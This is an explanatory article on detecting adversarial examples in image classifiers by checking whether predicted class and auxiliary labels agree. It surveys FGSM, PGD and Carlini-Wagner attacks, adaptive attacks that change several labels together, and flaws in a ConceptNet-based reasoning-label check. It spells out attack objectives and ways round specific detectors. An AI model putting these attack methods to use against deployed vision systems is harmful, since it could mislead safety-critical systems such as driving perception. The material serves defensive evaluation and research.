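# Detecting adversarial examples by checking consistency between multiple predicted label types

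## What is checked and how detection is measured

An adversarial example is an input changed by a small, deliberately chosen perturbation so that a model predicts wrongly. In the standard case, a photograph looks unchanged to a person, but an image classifier, a neural network that sorts pictures into classes, puts it in the wrong class, often with high confidence. Researchers have studied the effect in neural networks since about 2013, and the US standards institute NIST still described such systems as vulnerable when presenting its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Some defences train the network to classify altered inputs correctly. Others try only to detect the alteration, so that the system can decline to answer. One way to detect it is to have the system predict several kinds of label for the same input, such as "panda" together with "animal" and "paws", and reject the input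 if the labels are inconsistent. The main answer ("panda") is the class label, and any label used to check it is an auxiliary label.

The perturbation budget, ε, sets how small the attacker's change must be, as measured by a chosen norm. The L∞ norm measures the largest change to any single pixel value, so the attacker may alter every pixel as long as none changes by more than ε. The L2 norm measures the straight-line distance between the two images, and the L0 norm counts the altered pixels. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use all three and acknowledge that none matches human perception perfectly.

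A detection rate means little without its budget, because budgets differ a lot between datasets. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but only by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Those budgets are 30% and about 3% of the range from black to white.

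### Logits, heads and backbones

A classifier ends in a layer that computes one number per class, the logit. Logits can take any value, and the class with the highest one wins. To turn them into probabilities the network applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit z and divides by the sum of the results:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

Softmax turns logits of 5, 2 and 1 for three classes into probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, softmax suits a question with exactly one right answer. Properties such as "has paws" and "has fur" can both be true, so networks usually treat each as a separate yes-or-no question, with its own logit and the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A logit of 0 gives 50% and a logit of 2 gives about 88%, regardless of the other properties' logits.

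One network can predict both kinds of label. Its earlier layers, called the backbone, compute features of the image, and several heads, each a small set of final layers, turn those shared features into different outputs. In *Defending against Adversarial Attack towards Deep Neural Networks via Collaborative Multi-task Training*, for example, Wang, Li and colleagues (2018) attach a second logits layer to the last hidden layer of an ordinary classifier. Each kind of label can also have its own backbone, but this takes more computation.

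### Three ways to make an adversarial example

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, a number that is higher when the prediction is worse. An attacker who knows the weights can instead hold them fixed, compute how the loss changes with each pixel value (the gradient), and shift the pixels to raise the loss.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, do this in a single step, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

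x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct class and L the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction for each pixel value, so each value moves up or down by ε and the attack uses the whole L∞ budget in one step. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the class that the classifier GoogLeNet gave to a photograph with an ε of .007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. They explain this mainly by many small changes adding up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the perturbation shifts the output by εmn. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an ε of .007 shifts the output by more than 1,000 times m.

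Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps instead. It starts from a random point within the budget, moves every pixel value by a small amount α along the sign of the gradient, computes the gradient afresh at the new image, and repeats. Whenever a step leads outside the budget, a projection Π brings the image back, which under the L∞ norm just means clipping each pixel value to within ε of the original:

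xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Repeating the step helps because a deep network is not really linear, so the gradient at the original image is a poor guide farther from that image. Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST and up to 20 steps of 2 on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 network they trained to resist attack correctly classified 56.1% of the test images under FGSM and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD with the same perturbation limit.

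FGSM and PGD fix the size of the change and make the prediction as wrong as they can. The Carlini-Wagner attack fixes how wrong the prediction must be and searches for the smallest change that gets there. In its L2 version the attacker picks a target class t and minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

where Z stands for the logits. The first term is the squared size of the change. The second takes the highest logit among the other classes and subtracts the target's logit, so it is positive while another class still leads and falls as the target pulls ahead. Once the target leads by the margin κ, the term stops falling, and the attacker can gain only by shrinking the change. A binary search finds a suitable weight c. With κ = 0 the altered image barely crosses into the target class; a larger κ buys a confident wrong answer at the price of a larger perturbation.

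### From several labels to one decision

Detectors that check labels against each other mostly follow the same four steps. In a hypothetical example, a network has one head that predicts the class and another that predicts "has wheels". An attacker alters a picture of a horse so that the network classifies it as a truck.

1. Predict the labels. The class head gives 97% for truck and 2% for horse. The attacker paid no attention to the other head, which still gives only 5% for wheels.
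2. Look up which combinations are allowed. A table lists trucks with wheels and horses without.
3. Score the agreement. One simple score multiplies the heads' probabilities and takes the best allowed combination. Truck with wheels gets 0.97 × 0.05, or about 0.05, and horse without wheels gets 0.02 × 0.95, or about 0.02, so the score is 0.05. The unaltered picture, with 97% for horse and 5% for wheels, scores 0.92.
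4. Reject below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5 the system answers for the original picture and rejects the altered one.

The designs differ mainly in where the allowed label combinations come from and how finely they score consistency. Wang and colleagues use a simple yes-or-no check, rejecting any input whose pair of labels is not in their table.

A consistency check tests whether the predicted labels agree, not whether they are correct. An attacker who makes the model predict both "truck" and "has wheels" passes it, so detection depends heavily on how hard it is to change several labels at once. Ordinary mistakes also cause false alarms. If two heads are each right 95% of the time and err independently, almost 10% of unaltered inputs get at least one wrong label, and many of those will look like attacks.

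An older idea compares several predictions of the same label. An adversarial example made for one model may not fool another, so disagreement between models is a warning sign. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) instead run one model on the original image and on filtered copies, with fewer colour levels or some smoothing, and reject the image if the softmax outputs differ too much. Against attackers who ignored the check, their best combinations of filters detected 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST and about 85% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Although FGSM was the crudest of the attacks, it was among the hardest to detect, with a detection rate of 21% on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues suspect that its larger perturbations survive the filtering. A check across different kinds of label requires extra annotation and a list of which labels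 go together, whereas feature squeezing requires only a choice of filter, but a perturbation that merely survives filtering does not get past the cross-label check.

### Detection rates and false alarms

The detection rate is the share of adversarial examples that the check rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of unaltered inputs that it wrongly rejects. Both rates depend on which inputs are counted. Xu and colleagues report detection rates for adversarial examples that fooled the classifier. Their detector caught only 20% of the failed attempts on MNIST, so including those would have lowered the rate. *PASA* (2024), which presents a detector based on how sensitive a model's predictions and their explanations are to noise, counts as a false positive every natural image that the detector flags, including images the classifier would have got wrong, which are useful to reject.

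Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system gives an answer instead of rejecting. On unaltered inputs, it equals 1 minus the false positive rate. Coverage matters because a system that rejects nearly everything has a high detection rate but is useless.

All these figures depend on the threshold. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more ordinary inputs. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate across all thresholds. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen adversarial example as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unaltered input, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The AUC is useful for comparing detectors, but it includes performance at thresholds that nobody would use. Feature squeezing reached an AUC of 0.957 on CIFAR-10 but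 still missed more than 15% of successful attacks at a false positive rate of about 5%. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) recommend looking at the curve only up to false positive rates that a practitioner could tolerate.

A deployed system also has to fix its threshold in advance, and its false positive rate on new images may then differ from the intended rate. Xu and colleagues used a set of unaltered images to choose thresholds that rejected at most 5% of them. On new unaltered images, the false positive rate was 4.93% for CIFAR-10 but 8.33% for ImageNet.

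Whether 5% is low depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is an attack, and that a detector has a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate. Among a million inputs there are 1,000 adversarial examples, of which the detector rejects 950. It also rejects 5% of the 999,000 unaltered inputs, which makes 49,950 false alarms. So 950 of its 50,900 alarms are right, or about 1.9%. In general, for a share p of attacked inputs, a detection rate d and a false positive rate f,

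share of alarms that are right = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

Raising the detection rate to 100% would increase the 1.9% only to 2.0%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would increase it to 49%.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that looks for intruders in computer logs. If 20 of a million daily records showed signs of an intrusion, even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, put the false positive rate of most learned intrusion detectors at around 1 in 100. Laboratory tests on images tend to hide the problem. Xu and colleagues used equal numbers of altered and unaltered images, and with that mix 95% of the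 alarms from the detector in the worked example would be right. Nobody knows the true share of attacks for most image systems, and attackers can influence it. False alarms also do more harm when a rejection causes an unplanned stop on a motorway than when it only requires a second photograph.

### Attackers who know about the check

An unaware attack ignores the consistency check and usually targets only one output, most often the class label. An aware attack, often called adaptive, is designed with knowledge of the check. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) distinguish attackers who have the trained detector and can use its gradients from attackers who know only the method and its training procedure. The second kind of attacker has to train a substitute and hope that adversarial examples made for it also work on the real system.

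A detector that catches nearly all unaware attacks can still miss aware ones. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt a detector that adds a class for adversarial inputs to an ordinary classifier. On MNIST, it caught 98.5% of unaware attacks. When they aimed the same attack at the defended network, it succeeded every time, with perturbations only about 10% larger on average. They got past all ten detectors they examined.

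Even a published test against aware attacks is weak evidence that a defence works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they examined, although almost all had been published with such a test. The designers had often reused an attack built for an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The attack suited to a consistency check is a consistent attack, which moves all the checked labels to a wrong combination that the check accepts. In the invented case, it would change the labels from a horse without wheels to a truck with wheels. Such an attack is not always easy to carry out.

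## Why an attack must change several labels together

An attacker can have one of three goals against a network with several heads. The easiest is to make the class label wrong and ignore the other heads. Making every output wrong is harder. The hardest is the consistent attack, which makes the outputs wrong but consistent with each other.

An attack can reliably pass the check only if it makes the predicted labels consistent with each other. In the hypothetical case of the horse, an attack on the class head alone produces a truck without wheels, which is not in the table of allowed combinations. An attack on every output pushes the class head away from "horse" and the other head away from "no wheels", but without a target label for either, so it can easily end at a bird with wheels, which is also not allowed. Similarly, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection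 of Adversarial Attacks*, observed that in driving scenes one perturbation could ruin the outputs of both an object detector and a segmentation model and still leave the two inconsistent.

A consistent attack does not always have to change several labels. A deer without wheels is an allowed combination, so an attacker who will settle for any wrong class can turn the horse into a deer and leave the wheels head's prediction unchanged. A class is better protected when more auxiliary labels separate it from its nearest neighbours in the table. "Has wheels" does not separate horses from deer, while "has antlers" would separate at least some deer from horses. The defender has to guard against every wrong combination that the check accepts, because an untargeted attacker can choose the easiest one. Attacks that respect the allowed combinations already exist for object labels arranged in a hierarchy.

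### The joint objective

To carry out a consistent attack, the attacker picks an allowed combination with a wrong class, which gives one target label tₕ for each of the k heads. The attacker then looks for an image x′ within the perturbation budget that minimises a weighted sum of one loss per head:

λ₁L₁(x′, t₁) + λ₂L₂(x′, t₂) + … + λₖLₖ(x′, tₖ), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

PGD handles this sum like any single loss, except that it now steps down the gradient, towards the targets. The attacker doesn't need a gradient from the check, which may be just a yes-or-no table, because they use the table beforehand to choose the targets. An untargeted attacker can repeat the search for several allowed label combinations and keep whichever works.

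To make every output wrong, the attacker maximises the summed losses on the correct labels. *Adversarial Attack and Defense for LoRa Device Identification and Authentication* (2024) does this to a classifier that performs two tasks on radio signals. It takes a single FGSM step on the two losses, weighted 0.5 each, and reports that the attack is highly effective.

A weighted sum of the heads' losses can improve while one head becomes more confident in its target label and another barely changes. A consistency check rejects the result, because not all the labels have reached their targets. Giving each head the margin term of the Carlini-Wagner attack helps, because once a head reaches its margin, the rest of the perturbation goes to the heads that have not.

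### What each further label costs

A linear model shows how much harder it is to move two heads than one. Suppose that a perturbation δ changes the output of head 1 by g₁·δ and that of head 2 by g₂·δ, where the gradients g₁ and g₂ have length 1 and meet at an angle θ. Each output has to rise by 1 for its label to change. For one head alone, the shortest perturbation is the gradient itself, with length 1. For both heads, it points midway between the gradients:

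δ = (g₁ + g₂) / (1 + cos θ), with length √(2 / (1 + cos θ))

If the gradients coincide, the length is still 1, so changing the second label requires no extra perturbation. The length rises to 1.41 at 90° and 2 at 120°. It grows without limit as the angle approaches 180°, because a step that moves one head toward the label change the attacker wants moves the other away from it.

For k heads whose gradients are all at right angles to each other, the length is √k. More generally, if every pair of gradients has the same cosine c, the length is √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c)). The table compares right angles with angles of 60°, where c is 0.5.

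| Heads to change | All gradients at 60° | All gradients at 90° |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.15 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 1.35 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 1.41 | 10 |

Changing a hundred labels whose gradients are 60° apart takes about as large a perturbation as changing two whose gradients are 90° apart. So a designer who adds dozens of auxiliary labels may gain very little if the labels all respond to the same changes in the image.

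One reason the gradients could be similar is that the labels are related in meaning. Changes that make a picture look more like a truck probably also make it look more like something with wheels, since the network learned both labels from the same photographs. This would make consistent combinations of labels easier to reach than inconsistent ones, which is the opposite of what the defender wants.

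The other is a shared backbone. Every head's gradient with respect to the pixels passes through it, and it amplifies some changes to the image much more than others. Suppose two heads apply weights of (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, to the same two features. If the backbone makes the first feature ten times as sensitive to the pixels as the second, the heads' pixel gradients point along (10, 1) and (10, −1), only about 11° apart. But sharing does not always help the attacker. With weights of (1, 1) and (−1, 1), the same backbone would make the gradients point in almost opposite directions.

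Measurements on real networks suggest that sharing a backbone usually makes it easier for an attack on one task to damage the others. In *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on indoor scenes to predict each pixel's class (segmentation), distance from the camera (depth) and surface orientation. They attacked one task at a time and divided the damage to the other tasks by the damage to the target. As they went from separate backbones to a fully shared one, this ratio rose from 0.02 to 0.46 for attacks on segmentation, from 0.17 to 0.53 for surface orientation and from 0.08 to 0.15 for depth.

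### Do more tasks make a network more robust?

The best-known argument that they do comes from Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*. They define a network's vulnerability as the largest change in its joint loss that a perturbation of limited size can cause, averaged over the dataset. For very small perturbations, this is proportional to the average length of the joint gradient. The joint loss is the mean of the M task losses, so its gradient is the mean of the task gradients rᵢ, and gradients that point in different directions partly cancel. Their theorem is that

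vulnerability ∝ √( (1 + (2/M) · Σᵢ Σⱼ﹤ᵢ Cov(rᵢ, rⱼ) / Cov(rᵢ, rᵢ)) / M )

where Cov is the covariance, which measures how far two gradients vary together. For uncorrelated tasks, the covariances between tasks vanish and the vulnerability falls as 1/√M, so four tasks halve it. If the tasks are perfectly correlated, the expression equals 1 however many there are. When every pair has the same correlation ρ, it simplifies to √((1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M), which is the reciprocal of the length in the linear example, with ρ in place of the cosine. Both formulas describe the same effect. In the linear example the required shift is fixed and the perturbation grows, while in the theorem the perturbation is fixed and the shift shrinks.

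The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The perturbation must be small enough for a linear approximation, all tasks must have equal weight, and their gradients must have zero mean and the same distribution. The theorem also concerns the average loss, and an attacker can flip every label without raising that average much.

Mao and colleagues tested the idea on Cityscapes (street scenes) and Taskonomy (indoor scenes). They first treated labeling each pixel in segmentation as a separate task. The joint gradient became shorter as they included more pixels, fastest at first, when the few randomly chosen pixels were far apart and largely unrelated. Adding whole tasks also shortened it, except when the new task was depth estimation. They attribute this exception to the large range of depth values, which produces large losses and gradients.

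The gains under actual attack were more modest. On Cityscapes, one network learned segmentation alone, and another learned segmentation, depth and reconstruction of the input image. A PGD attack targeted all of each network's tasks together. Under attack, the first network scored 15.75 on segmentation and the second scored 16.36, where 100 means perfect overlap with the true regions. Both scored around 45 without an attack. Depth error under attack fell from 6.81 to 5.81, compared with less than 2 on unaltered images.

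They also trained 110 two-task networks on Taskonomy and attacked only the main task. In 90 of the 110, the main task was more robust than in a network trained on it alone, with an average relative improvement of about 10%. The theorem does not explain this result, because an attacker with one target follows a single gradient, with no other gradients to cancel it.

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues replied in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (2022) with a much larger study of 935 combinations of the same 11 Taskonomy tasks. They confirmed the benefit for attacks with an L2 budget. Under L∞ attacks, extra tasks did not reliably help, whether the attacker targeted one task or all of them. The benefit was also unreliable for budgets above 4/255 and for larger networks. When they attacked a single task in the two larger models from ResNet, a common family of image networks, 80% of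 the multi-task versions were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts.

The linear example suggests why the choice of norm could matter. If two heads depend on separate halves of the picture, their gradients are at right angles, so an attacker limited by the L2 norm needs a perturbation 1.41 times as long to move both heads as to move one. An L∞ limit lets every pixel change by up to ε, so the attacker can change the left half to move one head and the right half to move the other without needing a larger ε. Mao and colleagues derived their theorem for the L2 norm.

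Mao and colleagues did, however, see their gains under L∞ attacks, and the training weights may be part of the reason. They adjusted the weight of each auxiliary task, whereas Ghamizi and colleagues began with equal weights. When Ghamizi and colleagues switched to tuned weights, PGD did much less harm. In a network trained on segmentation and depth, an attack on segmentation increased its error by 86% with equal weights and by 52% with tuned ones. Under Auto-PGD, which adapts its step size during the attack, the increases were 91% with equal weights and 92% with tuned ones. The tuned weights had made the network harder for plain PGD to attack without making it more robust. An attack that Ghamizi and colleagues designed, which rebalances the tasks at every step, gave much the same result as Auto-PGD.

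Ghamizi and colleagues propose that a network's vulnerability depends more on which tasks it has than on how many. They derive an upper limit on how much adding a task can increase vulnerability. With equal task weights, this limit depends only on the average gradient lengths of the new task and the most vulnerable existing task. Vulnerability often rose in their measurements, mostly when they added segmentation, although an upper limit alone cannot show that it rises. They advise choosing auxiliary tasks that are hard to attack. Testing combinations of tasks on a small network can help with the choice, since its vulnerability across combinations correlated at 0.94 with that of a larger network.

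Both studies measure damage to the tasks, not evasion of a consistency check, so they leave open whether an attack could evade one. An attack that ruins every output may be very easy to detect, because the outputs will seldom agree. An attack that moves two labels just across their decision boundaries does little damage by these measures, but it passes the check if the new labels match.

### Attacks that balance the heads

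Since then, researchers have become better at attacking several outputs together. Zhang and colleagues found that simply adding up the losses often fails, because the task with the largest gradient dominates. In their networks, an attack on the sum behaved much like an attack on segmentation alone. Their remedy is to divide each task's gradient by its current loss before adding:

Σᵢ ∇Lᵢ / Lᵢ

This is the gradient of the sum of the logarithms of the losses, so the attacker gains as much from doubling a small loss as from doubling a large one. In a test using PGD with a budget of 8 against three tasks with separate backbones, the average relative drop in performance was 51% for the plain sum and 73% for the balanced version. With a fully shared backbone, the balanced attack reached 89%, but attacking depth alone gave an average of 106%. One very badly damaged task can push up this average,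 so a high value doesn't show that every task was badly damaged.

Balancing the sizes of the gradients does not help when they point in opposing directions. *DRIFT* (2026) measured the effect of such conflicts in an attack on a robot controller that generates actions by starting from random noise and removing it in several steps. A single adversarial patch had to disturb several of these denoising steps at once. The attack succeeded 92% of the time with 3 steps to disturb, 77% with 5 and 14.9% with 10. PCGrad, which removes from each gradient the part that works against another, raised these rates to 100%, 100% and 30.9%. The attack targeted denoising steps rather than labels, but the pattern fits the linear example and shows how much a low success rate can depend on the attacker's method.

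Similar conflicts appear between different kinds of vision task. *Bridging the Task Gap* (2025) describes attacks on both CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and a model for a finer-grained task. Optimising one perturbation for both models at once favoured the finer-grained task and weakened the attack on CLIP. Applying the finer-grained perturbation first produced images that fooled both models. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed vehicle camouflage that deceives an object detector together with a segmentation or depth model. They note that gradients from different networks may conflict on a car's door and agree on its roof, so they resolve the conflicts patch by patch.

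These attacks make several outputs wrong without requiring the wrong outputs to agree, so they don't show that consistent attacks are easy. But the same balancing methods work just as well when each loss pushes its output toward a chosen target, which removes one reason to think consistent attacks are impractical.

### Why the attacker must know about the check

A detector that has only been exposed to attacks designed without knowledge of it may have learned to recognise a side effect of those attacks. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors, one of which seemed to have found a statistical difference between adversarial and ordinary MNIST digits. They traced the difference to the image borders, which are almost always black in ordinary digits and which the usual attacks altered slightly. An attacker who knows this can leave the borders unchanged, and the difference was absent on CIFAR-10,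 whose images have no such border. Disagreement between labels could be a similar side effect. It appears when an attacker targets only one head, and an attacker who knows about the other heads doesn't have to do that.

Another of the ten detectors resembles a consistency check. It runs the network many times with a random part of its units switched off, a technique called dropout, and rejects the image if the outputs vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first tried attacking a single function that combined the classifier and the detector, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They then fixed a set of random versions of the network, gave each its own loss for the same target class, and minimised the sum, which is the joint objective with one term per version. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

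Having to change many predictions together forced the attacker to make larger perturbations, as the linear example predicts, but it did not stop the attack. The average L2 perturbation grew from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and about fivefold on CIFAR-10, although the changes to the CIFAR-10 images remained invisible. The detector was the only one of the ten that Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken. The 60% figure is also a reason to be cautious about published detection rates, because it reflected a badly chosen loss even though it came from experts who designed their attack with the detector in mind. Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone who proposes a detector build a loss function that is lowest when an image both fools the classifier and passes the check, and then minimize it with a strong iterative attack.

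### What a high detection rate would imply

Readers can judge whether a claimed detection rate is plausible even without a better attack. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that withstands every attack within a budget ε yields a classifier that withstands every attack within ε/2. To withstand these attacks, the detector must classify the original image correctly and either reject or correctly classify every altered image within ε. The classifier cannot reject images, so it must classify every image within ε/2 correctly.

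The construction first runs the detector on a possibly altered image x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the construction outputs the class of x̂. If the detector rejects it, the construction searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and outputs the class of that image.

Suppose the attacker moved the original image x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. The search will then find an image, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image x′ first, but x′ is also within ε/2 of x̂, and therefore within ε of x. The detector correctly classifies every image it accepts within that distance of x, so the answer is right. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

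Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust to ε/2 yields a detector robust to ε. The detector rejects an image whenever the classifier assigns a different class to another image within ε/2 of it. So if we ignore computing time, the option to reject images exactly doubles the perturbation size that a model can withstand.

The classifier would be too slow to deploy, because nobody can efficiently search all the images within ε/2 for a neural network. Tramèr argues that its existence would still be surprising, because robust classifiers today seem to be limited by data rather than computation. Standard adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but does much worse on new ones. The construction needs no further training data, only a slow search when the classifier is used, and no known method turns such a search into robustness. Tramèr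 acknowledges that this is an argument from experience, not a proof.

It gives a simple test for published figures. The share of images on which a detector withstands attack is at least

1 − (error rate on unaltered images + false positive rate + share of attacks missed)

A hypothetical CIFAR-10 detector has a 5% error rate, a 5% false positive rate and a 95% detection rate at an L∞ budget of 8/255. If the 95% held against every possible attack, the detector would withstand attack on at least 85% of images. That would imply a classifier equally robust at 4/255. Although the detection rate looks unremarkable, such a classifier would have set a record in 2021, when the best real classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%.

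Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One CIFAR-10 detector was claimed to reach 75% at an L2 budget of 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% at half that budget. Feature squeezing, another of the 12, was claimed to reach at least 67% on ImageNet, against 54% for the best classifier. Most of these detectors had been tested only against a fixed set of attacks, so their figures applied to those attacks, not to the worst case. Results for certified defences, which have mathematically proven guarantees, were consistent with the theorem. A certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255 on CIFAR-10, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

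The theorem applies to consistency checks because it makes no assumption about how a detector decides to reject. A rate of 95% against unaware attacks is believable because it doesn't measure the worst case, but the same rate against all attacks would need extraordinary evidence. Auxiliary labels are one possible explanation for beating the record. They add information about each training image that ordinary robust classifiers never receive, so a comparison with those classifiers is not quite fair. The theorem doesn't cover stickers and other adversarial patches. Its proof requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between two images can't exceed the sum of their distances to a third. The usual measure of a patch, the number of adjoining pixels it covers, doesn't obey this rule.

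## Class labels checked against reasoning labels

If an attacker can easily change one label, an obvious defense is to check the class against many others. *Unifying model explainability and robustness via reasoning labels* (Nanda, Ali and colleagues, from a NeurIPS 2019 workshop on safety and robustness in decision-making) describes a detector that predicts up to 538 reasoning labels in addition to the class. Reasoning labels are human-readable properties, such as "has paws", that should support the class.

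People often want an explanation so they can judge whether a prediction is sound. If a network predicts reasons along with the class, a program can make part of that judgement by checking whether the two are consistent. If the network labels a picture as a panda with tyres and windows, the prediction should not be trusted, whatever went wrong. Nanda and colleagues start from this use of explanations and describe the detection of adversarial examples as a by-product.

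Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues had already suggested a similar check in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). They measured how strongly a class prediction depends on a concept such as stripes. Images misclassified as zebras after a single targeted FGSM step showed a different pattern of dependence from real zebras. They suggested recording the usual pattern for each class and raising an alert when an image departs from it, but warned that this might not be enough for a defence.

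### The panda and the bus

Nanda and colleagues explain their check using a hypothetical classifier with two classes and six reasoning labels. Pandas have the labels "animal", "paws" and "spots", and buses have "tyres", "seats" and "engine".

| Predicted class | animal | paws | spots | tyres | seats | engine | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| panda | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | accept |
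| bus | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | accept |
| panda | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | reject |

The rejected prediction agrees with the panda's list on one of six labels, the absence of tyres. It agrees with the bus's list on five, so changing only the class and "tyres" would make it a consistent bus prediction.

The class head and the reasoning head both work on the last hidden layer of one network, and neither receives the other's output, so their predictions can contradict each other. Some other explainable classifiers work in sequence. The classifier in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples with Attributes* (Gulshad, Metzen and colleagues, 2019), for instance, predicts a bird's attributes and then chooses the species whose attributes are nearest. The class then follows from the attributes, so comparing the two leaves little to check.

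### Labels from ConceptNet

Nanda and colleagues drew the labels from ConceptNet without manual work. ConceptNet is an open database of everyday knowledge that links words by relations such as IsA and HasA. For each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, they collected the entries under nine relations, including IsA, HasA, UsedFor, AtLocation and the rather loose RelatedTo. They ranked the entries by score and kept the top 20 for a small label set and the top 60 for a large one. The labels included "wings", "feather" and "eggs" for birds, "bark", "pet" and "canine" for dogs, and "sky", "propeller" and "wings" for airplanes.

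Few of these labels belong to more than one class. The small set has 182 different labels, 18 fewer than ten classes with 20 labels each would have if they shared none. At most 18 labels can therefore belong to several classes, so at least 164 belong to only one. In the large set, at least 476 of the 538 labels belong to only one. If only dogs have the label "canine", it is present in exactly the training images whose class is "dog", and the network cannot learn a difference between the two.

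Every picture of a dog has the same target during training, with a 1 for each of the dog's 20 labels and a 0 for the other 162. The network minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

L = αL_clf + (1 − α)L_rsn

L_clf is the usual classification loss, and L_rsn treats each reasoning label as a separate yes-or-no question. Nanda and colleagues trained networks with α set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, where a higher value gives the class more weight. A reasoning label counts as present when its sigmoid output is above 0.5.

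### The matching threshold

The check accepts an input if the share of matching reasoning labels reaches a threshold t:

(1/R) · Σᵢ [r̂ᵢ = rᵢ(ŷ)] ≥ t

R is the number of reasoning labels, r̂ᵢ is the prediction for label i, and rᵢ(ŷ) is the table's value of label i for the predicted class ŷ. The bracket is 1 if r̂ᵢ equals rᵢ(ŷ) and 0 otherwise.

At t = 1.00, a single wrong label is enough to reject an input. If each output were independently right 99.9% of the time, all 182 would be right for 83% of inputs and all 538 for only 58%. Errors tend to occur together, because the labels share a backbone and most of them repeat the class, so actual coverage can be much higher.

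A looser threshold of 0.90 allows 18 mismatches in the small set. Two classes that share s of their 20 labels differ in 2(20 − s) places, which is at most 18 when s is 11 or more. An attacker could then change the predicted class from one to the other and pass the check without changing any reasoning labels. At most one pair of classes can be that close, because two such pairs would need at least 22 repeated labels and the total of 182 allows only 18. If such a pair exists, plausible candidates are automobile and truck, or cat and dog.

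The rule has a second weakness at this threshold, and it affects every class. It counts a correctly absent label the same as a correctly present one, and most labels should be absent for any given class. If the network predicts no reasoning labels at all, 162 of the 182 still match, or 89%. If it predicts just two of the 20 labels for "dog" and no others, 164 match, and the check accepts "dog". An attacker who moves an input between classes that share no labels therefore has to erase the 20 old labels but produce only two of the new ones.

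| At t = 0.90 | Small set | Large set |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning labels in all | 182 | 538 |
| Labels per class | 20 | 60 |
| Mismatches allowed | 18 | 53 |
| Shared labels at which a changed class passes unaided | 11 | 34 |
| Labels of the predicted class that suffice if no others appear | 2 | 7 |

Tripling the number of labels per class hardly changes the result. A score that divides the number of labels in both lists by the number in at least one list would change it, giving the dog with two labels 10% instead of 90%.

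### Accuracy on ordinary images

A network that Nanda and colleagues trained on the classes alone reached 88.12% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images. With reasoning labels and t = 1.00, accuracy on the accepted images was higher for every α and both label sets, but the consistency check rejected some images. Raising α increased accuracy on the accepted images but slightly reduced their number. Using the large label set or stopping training earlier had the same effects, but more strongly. Lowering t to 0.90 increased the number of accepted images but reduced accuracy on them.

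Higher accuracy on accepted images is a weak result by itself, because almost any sensible way of rejecting hard images produces it. If a classifier with 88.12% accuracy rejects a tenth of its inputs and half of those are mistakes, accuracy on the rest rises to 92.4%. An ordinary classifier can do this without extra labels by rejecting images on which its highest softmax probability is low. Reasoning labels help only if they give higher accuracy than this method at the same coverage, and the 2019 paper does not compare the two.

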